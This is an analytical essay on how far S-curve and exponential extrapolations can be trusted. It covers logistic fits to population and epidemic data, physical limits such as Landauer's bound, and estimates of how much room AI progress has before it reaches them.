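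The larger problem is that the 13 percent figure gives only a minimum for the remaining growth. If nobody can see a bend, the quantity is probably under 13 percent of its ceiling and can grow by at least a factor of seven or eight. Modis needs the seedling rule to get a maximum, but that rule compares a quantity with its own final size, while the quantity's effect on society depends on its absolute size. Anyone who thought in 1975 that computer chips already mattered would have concluded from the rule that transistor counts could grow about tenfold, but they grew more than 100,000-fold by 2010.

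Modis and Kurzweil disagree about whether computing is at its knee today. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that the physics of computation leaves room for computing per dollar to improve trillions of times more. If that is right, computing is at about a trillionth of its ceiling, and no conceivable growth data could show how far away the ceiling is. Vernor Vinge, replying to the same chapter, asks what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. This is the better question, since even a further sevenfold increase would be enough if that level were only three times today's.

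### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

Forecasters usually have a computer find the ceiling, growth rate and inflection date that best fit the data. To test how reliable the resulting ceilings are, Alain Debecker and Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the size of the errors and the length of the record. Their paper, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports as a rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the uncertainty in the ceiling is below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

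A curve fitted to the data gives a dependable estimate of the ceiling only late in the growth. Someone who wants to know whether a trend has one doubling left or ten will not get a dependable answer from the fit until only one is left.

Forecasts made before that point also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, had made, by his estimate, between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits to historical data, and warns that all fitting programs are biased toward a low ceiling. The curve flattens as early and as low as the program allows, and noisier data make the bias worse. Modis usually makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, though he noted that this was within the expected error. The bias affects any logistic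 curve fitted to a trend that is still rising, including curves fitted to AI data.

Some early fits succeed. Using figures up to 1988, Modis projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all US deaths, while other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. AIDS deaths did level off near that share around 1995, then fell. But when he returned to the data ten years later, some of the old values had changed by up to 80 percent, so it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the method.

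Modis's two fits to world population show a kind of error that the simulations leave out. Fitting data from 1900 to 2009 gave a curve that stays below 10 billion through 2100. Fitting data from the time of Christ to 2000 gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way at 90 percent confidence. Even the bottom of that range is more than 40 times 10 billion. Modis suggests that further S-curves might follow the present one, which would reconcile the two fits.

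By Yule's test, a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising cannot be on a logistic curve. World population fails this test over the longer record. By Modis's own figures, it grew from about 150 million at the time of Christ to 700 million in the mid-seventeenth century, or roughly 0.09 percent a year, and then to 1.2 billion by 1850, or 0.27 percent a year. The stated uncertainty of 75 percent covers errors in the data but not the mistake of fitting the wrong curve.

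### The American population after 1920

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and found a ceiling of 197 million. The population in 1910 was 92 million, 47 percent of the ceiling, so their data covered nearly half the curve. Census errors are also much smaller than 10 percent. By Debecker and Modis's rule, the ceiling should have been accurate to within about 20 percent.

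Pearl and Reed cautioned that fitting a curve cannot prove the law behind the growth. They checked the forecast against later censuses, and Pearl, Reed and Kish refitted the curve with the three new counts in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940).

| Year | Curve from 1920 (millions) | Curve from 1940 (millions) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
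| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | about 151 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | about 179 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

For thirty years the original forecast was very good. It was 1.6 percent too high in 1920, 0.25 percent too low in 1930 and 3.7 percent too high in 1940. The new curve had a lower ceiling, 184 million. Pearl and colleagues judged that both curves fitted all sixteen censuses very well, but declined to say which would make the better forecast for 1950.

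Both were too low, and by 1960 neither was close. Davis's *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* gives an increase of 28 million, or about 18.5 percent, for the 1950s, and the table's populations for 1950 and 1960 are calculated from those figures. Speaking in August 1960, Davis traced the upsurge to more and earlier marriages and higher fertility from the 1940s on. He called the future course of Pearl and Reed's curve "wholly unbelievable." According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, the U.S. population passed Pearl and Reed's limit of about 200 million in 1968 and had reached 319 million when the article appeared. Pearl later put the limit for the whole world at 2 billion, which the population had passed by 1930.

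The bend in the data reflected a real slowdown in American population growth, which had been tapering off since 1860 and slumped in the 1930s. But the curve estimated where growth would end if marriage, childbearing and immigration continued as before, and adding thirty more years of data made the estimate less accurate. Pearl and his colleagues had always said that the forecast assumed no serious change in the conditions of growth, and that they would fit a new curve if one occurred. Modis adds a similar caveat when he says that his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances," meaning the kinds of events that happened during the period of the data. The caveat is reasonable, but the forecaster must still predict whether conditions will change, and neither the curve nor simulations that draw all their data from a curve with a constant ceiling can help with that.

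### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

An epidemic can complete an S-curve in weeks, so researchers can soon compare forecasts with outcomes. The curve shows total cases over time, and its inflection point is the day new cases peak.

*Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020) compared several S-shaped curves on data from China. In Shanghai, forecast error shrank exponentially as the researchers added days of data, while the error in fitting past data hardly changed. How well a curve fit the past therefore did not show how well it would forecast. Before the inflection point at the end of January, none of the curves reliably forecast the final size. The study also found that the logistic curve underestimates an epidemic's size, as Modis warned, while the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-curve, overestimates it.

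*COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) proposed judging a fit by comparing the latest count with the fitted maximum. This is sensible late in an outbreak, but early on, if the fitted maximum is too low, the epidemic looks further along than it is, and the fit therefore looks more reliable.

Better data help less than one might hope. In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem generated data from an exact logistic curve, added random errors with a variance of one millionth, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the estimated inflection point varied. They describe the problem as ill-conditioned, which means that tiny changes in the data produce large changes in the answer. They conclude that even under these ideal conditions, long-term prediction is inherently difficult with any algorithm.

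Turning points are easier to recognize after they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied the Richards curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which leveled off and then started growing again. The method could detect the three turning points five to ten days after they happened. In the second wave, the turning point came on May 24. Using data up to May 25, the estimated final total was 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by June 6 it had settled at about 249, just outside the first range.

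The most thorough of these tests used Spain's counts of active cases from March 1 to March 29, 2020. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) extended a standard epidemic model to include people who enter lockdown and may leave it again. They fitted the model to the counts and calculated the full range of parameters compatible with them, not just the best fit. The model matched the past well, but its 95 percent range for the future included both an epidemic that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. The lockdown produced a peak in only 26 percent of the compatible parameter sets.

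The peak came around April 18. Spain had closed all nonessential businesses on March 30, the day after the data ended. The closure may have helped cause the peak, so the timing of the peak does not make the 26 percent figure wrong. After the peak, it was still hard to predict when the epidemic would end. A fit to data through May 9 left an uncertainty of about three months in when cases would fall below 1,000.

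Castro and colleagues then removed measurement error by generating data from the model's own equations. Fits to the growing phase still produced a wide range of possible futures, and adding data did not always narrow it. Lockdown would never bring this simulated epidemic under control, yet the fit gave a 3 percent chance that it would.

In a simulated epidemic, even a slowdown is not good evidence that growth will stop. A lockdown that is too weak slows the epidemic, and the curve bends for some time before settling into a new exponential with a lower rate. With the parameters used in the simulation, active cases double about every 1.7 days before the lockdown and would eventually double about every 31 days under it. Growth would then continue until the epidemic ran short of people to infect. A logistic curve fitted during the slowdown would still show a ceiling, because a logistic curve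 slows only as it approaches one.

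## How far away the physical limits are

Growth data rarely show where a ceiling is, but physics sometimes does. A forecast is false if it predicts a level above the ceiling. If the predicted level is below the ceiling, the quantity can still reach it, though perhaps later than predicted.

For a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, the delay follows from the relation 1/x = 1/E + 1/K. By the time the logistic curve reaches F, its matching exponential has reached F/(1 − F/K). The logistic curve is therefore late by

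log₂(1/(1 − F/K))

doubling times. If the ceiling is only 10 percent above F, the delay is about three and a half doubling times. If the ceiling is twice F, the delay is one doubling time, and if it is ten times F, about a seventh of one. For a quantity that doubles every two years, a ceiling a thousand times higher than the forecast level delays the forecast by about a day.

### Limits that no technology can move

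Physical law sets some limits that would bind any civilization. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 13 orders of magnitude more than people now use. Any power beyond that would have to come from other stars, which nothing can reach faster than light. Ord notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and at best cubic, because the volume within reach grows as the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion at the speed of light, doubling that volume would take another 260 years, and doubling it again would take about 330 more.

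A computer that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is called Landauer's limit, after Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. A colder chip has a lower limit, but cooling it takes energy, and even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the colder chip saves unless the surroundings are also cold. The only known way around the limit is reversible computing, which avoids erasing anything by keeping enough information at every step to run the calculation backward.

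The physical limits are very high. Practical limits, such as the supply of electricity, chips, money and data, constrain growth much earlier, but people can raise them by building and spending more.

### Growth whose limit physics can date

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky assumes the world economy grows 2 percent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. He assumed a doubling every 15 years, which would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years.

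The date when growth must stop hardly depends on how high the limit is. If Karnofsky's count of atoms were too low by a factor of a thousand, growth could go on for ten more doublings, or 350 years. The step from atoms to economic value is weaker. Some readers objected that creative people could keep improving the quality of life without using more material, and Karnofsky wrote *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* for them. In the original essay, he allows that an economy might support several of today's civilizations per atom, but only after changes far greater than any in human history.

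Other readers accepted the calculation but thought the ceiling was too far off to matter. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, paraphrases their reaction as "Call me in a few thousand years." They are right that this ceiling is no argument against a forecast of 2 percent growth until 2100. Karnofsky uses the calculation to show that the present growth rate can last for at most another 82 centuries or so and is therefore unusual in the long run of history. The ceiling also gets much closer if growth speeds up. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years.

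Energy use is tied more firmly to physics than economic value is. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, the physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing, people would use as much power as all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. Karnofsky reports that the calculation uses a growth rate of 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century.

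Murphy also gives a much earlier date, a little over 400 years from now, when Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. The surface now averages about 288 kelvin. At 373 kelvin, where water boils, Earth would radiate (373/288)⁴, or about 2.8, times as much heat as it does today. To maintain that temperature, people would have to release 1.8 times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. That is between 10,000 and 20,000 times present energy use, a level that tenfold growth each century would reach in slightly more than four centuries.

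Solar panels on the ground largely avoid the problem, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they use anyway. But at this growth rate they would run out of sunlight at around the same time. People would presumably cut back well before the oceans boiled, so 400 years is an upper bound. That leaves room for only about 14 doublings, so a forecast of 20 doublings of energy use on Earth is wrong whatever the historical record looks like.

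### The ceilings that might apply to AI

Nobody can do the same sum for intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Ord instead lists the places where an AI system's growing ability might level off:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, can lose a game that favors its opponent, and may be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- The limits of intelligence per unit of resources. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and a mind that used them all might be more intelligent.
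- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it runs on.
- Training data. Developers have little data on skills that people cannot put into words, or on the context in which people use them.
- The AI that starts the process, whose own limitations may stall the ascent before any of the other ceilings matter.

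Growth stops at the lowest limit it faces. Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that only the limits of intelligence itself would stop the improvement, and then treat the resulting system as perfectly rational or all-knowing. A critic can just as easily make the opposite mistake by showing that silicon or training data will run short and then writing as if physics had ruled out further progress.

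Ord gives no figures for these ceilings, but figures exist for some practical limits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees a significant chance that growth in the inputs to AI will slow in the near future as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, recruiting or energy. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also includes what is in effect a ceiling on revenue. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031, after only about 12 doublings. The group admits there is "something silly" about the extrapolation, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off, but gives the result some weight because AI could in principle do everything. AI could also raise the ceiling by enlarging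 the economy.

The LessWrong post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* illustrates the limit on data by comparing a leading model of 2026, trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, with one that developers might train in 2028 with 2 × 10²⁸, or 15 times as much computing. A sparser design, which uses a smaller fraction of the network for each piece of text, would double the gain to 30 times. But the 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as developers could supply, so the post gives about 20 times as a guess at the real gain. On these figures, a severe shortage of data would reduce growth from about five doublings to a little over four, so a limit can slow growth without stopping it.

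### Forethought's three estimates

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the total distance to those limits in effective compute. Researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by a "compute efficiency gain," as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a new method achieves the same ability with a tenth of the compute, the gain is ten. Forethought considers gains from better software, better chips and more chips. Because these gains multiply, the total in orders of magnitude is the sum of the three.

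| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (range 9 to 15) | 40 |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 20 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about 14 | 47 |

Forethought's software estimate starts from the computing a brain does over a lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10²⁴ operations. It assumes that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, as it would if the increase from GPT-4 matched the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is 100,000 times as much computing as a person needs to learn, which leaves room for software to improve by five orders of magnitude if each operation is as useful in the model as in the brain.

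Software could also learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and Forethought regards the brain as severely undertrained. The brain also evolved through blind search, under biological constraints that computers do not share. Davidson and Houlden, whose work Forethought cites, judged that improvements of this kind could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

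More than half of the 12 orders of magnitude therefore come from judgments about how much better than a brain a learner could be, and nobody has built such a learner to test them. The other five depend on which model is the starting point. With a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, the 2026 figure in the LessWrong post, the gap to human learning shrinks to about three orders and the midpoint to about ten. This still assumes that an operation in the model does as much as one in a brain, which could be wrong in either direction. The estimate also covers only training efficiency, and Forethought expects other software gains to raise it somewhat.

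The estimate for chips is better founded. Forethought assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, because two numbers go in and only one comes out. It rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by ten gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, so the remaining improvement is a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

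Only about two of those orders of magnitude are available within the current chip paradigm, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought uses. The rest would need technology that does not exist yet. Landauer's limit is also a minimum, and a switch that has to work fast and reliably may need much more energy. If reliable logic took one electronvolt per erased bit, about 55 times the minimum, the remaining improvement would fall from 6.5 orders to about 4.7. Reversible computing would increase the remaining improvement.

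For chip production, Forethought uses energy as a stand-in for the number of chips. It estimates that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share could grow about a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could then increase total energy capture by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by about 300,000, or five and a half orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five. Capturing everything the Sun emits would add another nine.

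This estimate has the firmest physical basis, because astronomers have measured the Sun's output, but it is the least realistic as a plan. If the factor of 3,000 applies to all the energy that people now use, it equals about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, including the oceans. The hundredfold increase in AI's share is closer to a practical limit. It allows between six and seven doublings at today's energy supply and chip efficiency, and further growth would require new power plants or more efficient chips.

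The estimates add up to about 12 orders of magnitude for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone and 18 if AI also improves chip technology. If AI and robots build the chips too, the total is 23 with energy from Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It sets aside human constraints and warns that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

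Some of these uncertainties matter more than others. Lowering the software figure to 10 and the chip figure to 4.7 still leaves a total of about 20 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth, or 67 doublings. But the case for a forecast that relies on software alone depends entirely on the comparison with the brain.

### From orders of magnitude to years

How long 40 doublings of software last depends on the doubling time, which has lately been short. The LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports that, by most measurements, the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about three a year. Its overall best guess for software progress is higher, at 6.3 times a year. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 7.6 and 4.5 months. The table also includes a much lower ceiling, 3 orders of magnitude above the present level.

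| Doubling time | 3 orders | 12 orders | 23 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 80 years | 153 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 40 years | 76 years |
| 7.6 months | 6 years | 25 years | 48 years |
| 4.5 months | 4 years | 15 years | 29 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 3 years | 6 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 9 months | 18 months |

At the 7.6-month rate, software would take 19 to 31 years to cover Forethought's range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude. The range is wide but still relevant to forecasts, since another five years of steady software progress would fall well short of the low end and another fifty would exceed the high end.

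The short doubling times at the bottom of the table may be impossible for a different reason. Ord points out that growth can be limited in speed as well as in level, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. An AI system might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier forecast that the AI Futures Project has since revised, put superintelligence's research pace at 2,000 times that of humans. At that pace, a doubling time of 7.6 months would shrink to about three hours, and all 40 doublings would take less than five days, which is less time than it takes to train a single large model.

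A limit on how fast AI can improve would make its progress take longer, perhaps years instead of days. That would give people much more time to react, but it would not change how capable AI can eventually become.

### How far above human ability

Chalmers agreed that physics would eventually stop the doublings, but he saw little reason to think that the limit on intelligence is close to the human level. This is the standard reply to the objection that intelligence has a ceiling.

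Evolution is very unlikely to have stopped just below the highest level of intelligence that physics allows, and Forethought's figures give some support for this. If a person's learning takes 10²⁴ operations over about thirty years, or a billion seconds, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. It runs on about 20 watts, so it performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is better than a current chip, but Landauer's limit for conventional computing is nearly six orders of magnitude higher. A computer can also be larger than a brain and use more power.

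It is uncertain whether more computing would bring much more ability. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala examined this question using research on how human experts mentally simulate situations and recognize patterns. Sotala concluded that limits on prediction are real but in practice hardly restrict how capable AI could become, and that AI might master fields that are now too hard for people.

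The LessWrong post *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* gives a less generous estimate. It equates the range of human IQs, about 90 points from three standard deviations below the average to three above, with nearly two orders of magnitude of effective training compute. On that scale, Forethought's 12 orders of software progress would add about 540 points. The post describes an IQ of 3,000 as implausible even for a civilization that used all the power of its star. IQ tests do not measure levels near these, so the numbers are only an index. But they illustrate how a ceiling could allow a trillionfold increase in effective compute while allowing ability to increase only a few times.

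The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022), which would hold even if the physical limits were extremely high. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, and that one slowly improving part can hold back a whole system. Growth could then fade long before it came near a physical limit.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the AI Futures Project, gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. It estimates how long each doubling of research speed would take after AI takes over AI research, if AI systems improved only their judgment about which experiments to run. With the median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. If the doublings of effective compute lengthened at the same rate, starting from six months, the first ten would take 13 years and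 all 40 would take almost 3,700 years. Progress in the full model is faster because computing power also grows, and in 38 percent of its simulations the doublings get shorter instead of longer.

So Thorstad's objection, like the ceiling argument, can refute a particular forecast only if it includes a number. Tom Davidson, whose work with Houlden went into Forethought's software estimate, had earlier suggested one. In a passage quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he guessed that if software progress began to accelerate by itself, the acceleration would last for only 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. This is consistent with a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away, because growth can stop accelerating with most of that distance left.

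Whether 2 or 3 orders of magnitude would be enough depends on the forecast. On the logarithmic scale above, they would be worth about 90 to 135 IQ points, which would take a machine that started at the level of a good researcher well past any human. They would probably fall short of Chalmers's standard, a lead as large as a human's over a mouse. The AI Futures Project sets a much lower bar for superintelligence. Under its definition, an AI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project reports that the limits of intelligence usually have little effect on how soon its simulations reach that bar.

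AI 2027's estimate is much less certain for the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to full superintelligence. The report put the time human researchers would need for this step, working only on software, at 95 years, with an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of research would take 500 years.

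## Whether new technologies can keep an exponential going

Most of the improvement that physics still allows in computer chips would need technology that does not exist yet. Ray Kurzweil expects that technology to arrive in time, because in computing new technology always has. If he is right, computing will keep improving after silicon chips reach their limit, as it did after vacuum tubes reached theirs.

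### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) agrees with critics that each "paradigm," his word for a method of solving a problem, follows an S-curve, growing exponentially only until it exhausts its potential. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. But he argues that when one paradigm is exhausted, people switch to a new one, so the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

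Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Because the growth rate itself was rising, Kurzweil claims that the growth was faster than exponential.

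He also argues that successors arrive because engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and because spending on computing grows as computers improve. In *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he adds that the pressure to find a new paradigm increases as the limits of the old one become apparent. Engineers turned to transistors when they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum.

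### A chain of S-curves in numbers

Suppose a technology's output follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10, doubling every year at first and reaching half its ceiling in year 10. Each successor has a ceiling ten times higher and reaches half of it ten years later. The table shows the combined output of five such technologies, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

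| Year | On time, ceilings rise tenfold | Each wait five years longer than the last | On time, ceilings rise by 90 | No successor after the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| 30 | 620 | 140 | 205 | 610 |
| 40 | 6,207 | 1,080 | 440 | 1,109 |
| 50 | 61,100 | 1,413 | 765 | 1,110 |

When successors arrive on time and their ceilings rise by a constant factor, the total grows about tenfold per decade. If the chain of technologies were endless, it would grow exactly tenfold, because each technology would have a counterpart ten years later at the same stage with ten times the ceiling. Growth is uneven between handovers, so in year 25 the total is 138, about 29 percent below the straight line that joins the totals for years 20 and 30 on a logarithmic chart.

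The long-run growth rate is the logarithm of the factor by which each technology's ceiling exceeds the last, divided by the time between technologies. In the example, ceilings rise tenfold every ten years, so the total doubles every three years, although each technology doubles every year when it is new. If a successor takes twenty years instead of ten, its ceiling must be a hundred times higher to keep the same growth rate. Growth slows if the waits keep lengthening while the factor stays at ten. It also slows if each ceiling is higher by a fixed amount rather than a fixed factor, and in that case the total does not double in the last decade of the example.

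Adding a fourth technology raises the total by less than 2 percent up to year 30, but makes it 55 times higher by year 50. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from a chart of the total up to year 30 about whether another technology is coming. Looking at each technology separately would help, because in year 30 the fourth is already producing about 10 and doubling every year. Ge and colleagues have used a chain of just two technologies to model AI progress.

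### From four handovers to a fifth

Kurzweil's chart contains four handovers between paradigms. The inference that remains is:

> A successor has always come. Therefore a successor will come.

Inferring future handovers from past ones has the same form as inferring future doublings from past ones, and the ceiling argument applies in the same way. If any absolute limit exists, some technology in the chain must be the last to raise the total much. Four successful handovers are compatible with that technology being the sixth or the sixtieth. They are also compatible with handovers being risky. If each had only an 80 percent chance of happening on time, four in a row would still succeed 41 percent of the time, and the chance of three more would be about even.

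Kurzweil relies on more than the count. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he wrote that before extending an exponential, forecasters must check that the paradigms to support it "are available and will not saturate." He thereby concedes the main point of the ceiling argument, but critics must also examine the candidates he names, which include three-dimensional silicon chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing.

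A new technology can get past a limit specific to the old one, such as the minimum size of a working vacuum tube, but not a limit on the energy or matter available to every technology. If the absolute limit in the example were a million, the sixth technology would reach it and the seventh could do no better.

Kurzweil agrees that such limits exist but calls them "not very limiting." In a 2005 chapter reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he estimates that the matter and energy of the solar system could support at least 10⁷⁰ calculations per second. Starting from 10²⁰ and doubling every year, computing would reach that rate in 166 years. His estimate depends on reversible computing. Under Landauer's limit, conventional computers running at room temperature on the Sun's whole output could erase only about 10⁴⁷ bits per second, which the same growth would reach in about 90 years.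 Both limits are too distant to refute his forecasts for the middle of this century, but new technologies cannot keep the growth going forever, and by his own account the limits become an issue within a couple of centuries.

### Computing after Moore's warning

In February 2003, Gordon Moore told a conference of circuit designers that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever" and that their job was "delaying forever." His *Keynote Transcript* (2003) shows how hard it is to tell a real limit from an apparent one.

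Moore once thought that the features on a chip could not get much smaller than one micron, a couple of wavelengths of visible light. After manufacturers moved to ultraviolet light, he thought the limit might be a quarter of a micron. By 2003 manufacturers were mass-producing chips with features of 0.09 microns. Around the time of Intel's founding, he also calculated that insulating layers thinner than 100 nanometers would be unreliable, but by 2003 the layers were a couple of nanometers thick.

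Processor performance had doubled about every 20 months since 1971, and Moore saw "no sign of decelerating." But clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, leveled off around 2004. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz that year. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz, an increase of about 60 percent in two decades.

The physics of chips, unlike the performance data, gave some warning of this. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so halving the voltage cuts power to a quarter. Manufacturers had gone from 12 volts to 5 and then lower still, which made much of the increase in speed possible. Moore suspected that voltage would stop falling at around one volt, and he was more worried about current leaking through the transistors, which was rising steeply. "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop," he said.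 Once manufacturers could hardly lower the voltage any further, raising the clock speed made chips produce more heat.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which kept total computing per dollar growing. But extra processors do much less to speed up a program whose steps must run one after another, so whether exponential growth continued after 2004 depends on whether one measures total computing per dollar or the speed of such programs.

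Kurzweil's argument becomes too easy to make if a forecaster may switch to a new measure whenever the old one levels off, because some successor will always turn up. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, Moore wrote that people had come to apply the name "Moore's law" to nearly any exponential change in technology. Kurzweil, to his credit, fixed his measure in advance as calculations per second for $1,000.

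Kurzweil's formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for 2000, and he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ around 2023, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for $1,599 in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary arithmetic operations per second. Per $1,000, that is about 1/400 of the forecast, or about 1/50 if we count the much less precise operations that AI programs can use. Speed per dollar therefore doubled between 14 and 17 times in 23 years, not the 23 times he forecast, so it kept growing exponentially but without the acceleration he had built into his formula.

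Three-dimensional computing, the successor he thought "obvious," has arrived only in part. Makers of flash memory stack hundreds of layers of cells, but processors are still mostly flat. In 2003 Moore doubted that anything would broadly replace silicon, because the industry had spent well over $100 billion on research and a rival would have to match the result more or less in one step. In 2026 the leading AI processors are still silicon integrated circuits. Nvidia's Rubin, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. That is about 22 doublings from the 65,000 components of 1975, or one every 2.3 years. Moore's rate of one every two years would have produced three more.

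Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, the integrated circuit, has lasted longer than he predicted, and the industry has not yet had to show that it can replace this technology. The growth since 2001 mostly shows how far engineers could improve it.

### The speed curve

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine made the same argument about vehicles forty years before Kurzweil's essay. Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, taken from an essay of 1961, describes how the speed of each new means of transport rose sharply and then leveled off, and a newer one took over. A horse could carry a rider at about 30 miles an hour, and trains were several times faster by 1905. The airplane began at 30 miles an hour in 1903 and reached 500 in the late 1930s, and ballistic rockets came next.

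According to Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew this curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. This was an impressive success for a forecast that relied on a successor to the airplane, though rocket engineers were already developing one.

Stine then extended the curve, which bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. It implied that vehicles carrying people would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982." He admitted he had no idea how, but concluded that a breakthrough must be coming. His curves also indicated that life expectancy and the energy available to each person would head to infinity before 2000. *PREDICTION*, a comment written 35 years later, finds many of the key ideas of the singularity in the essay and calls the speed forecast "deeply flawed."

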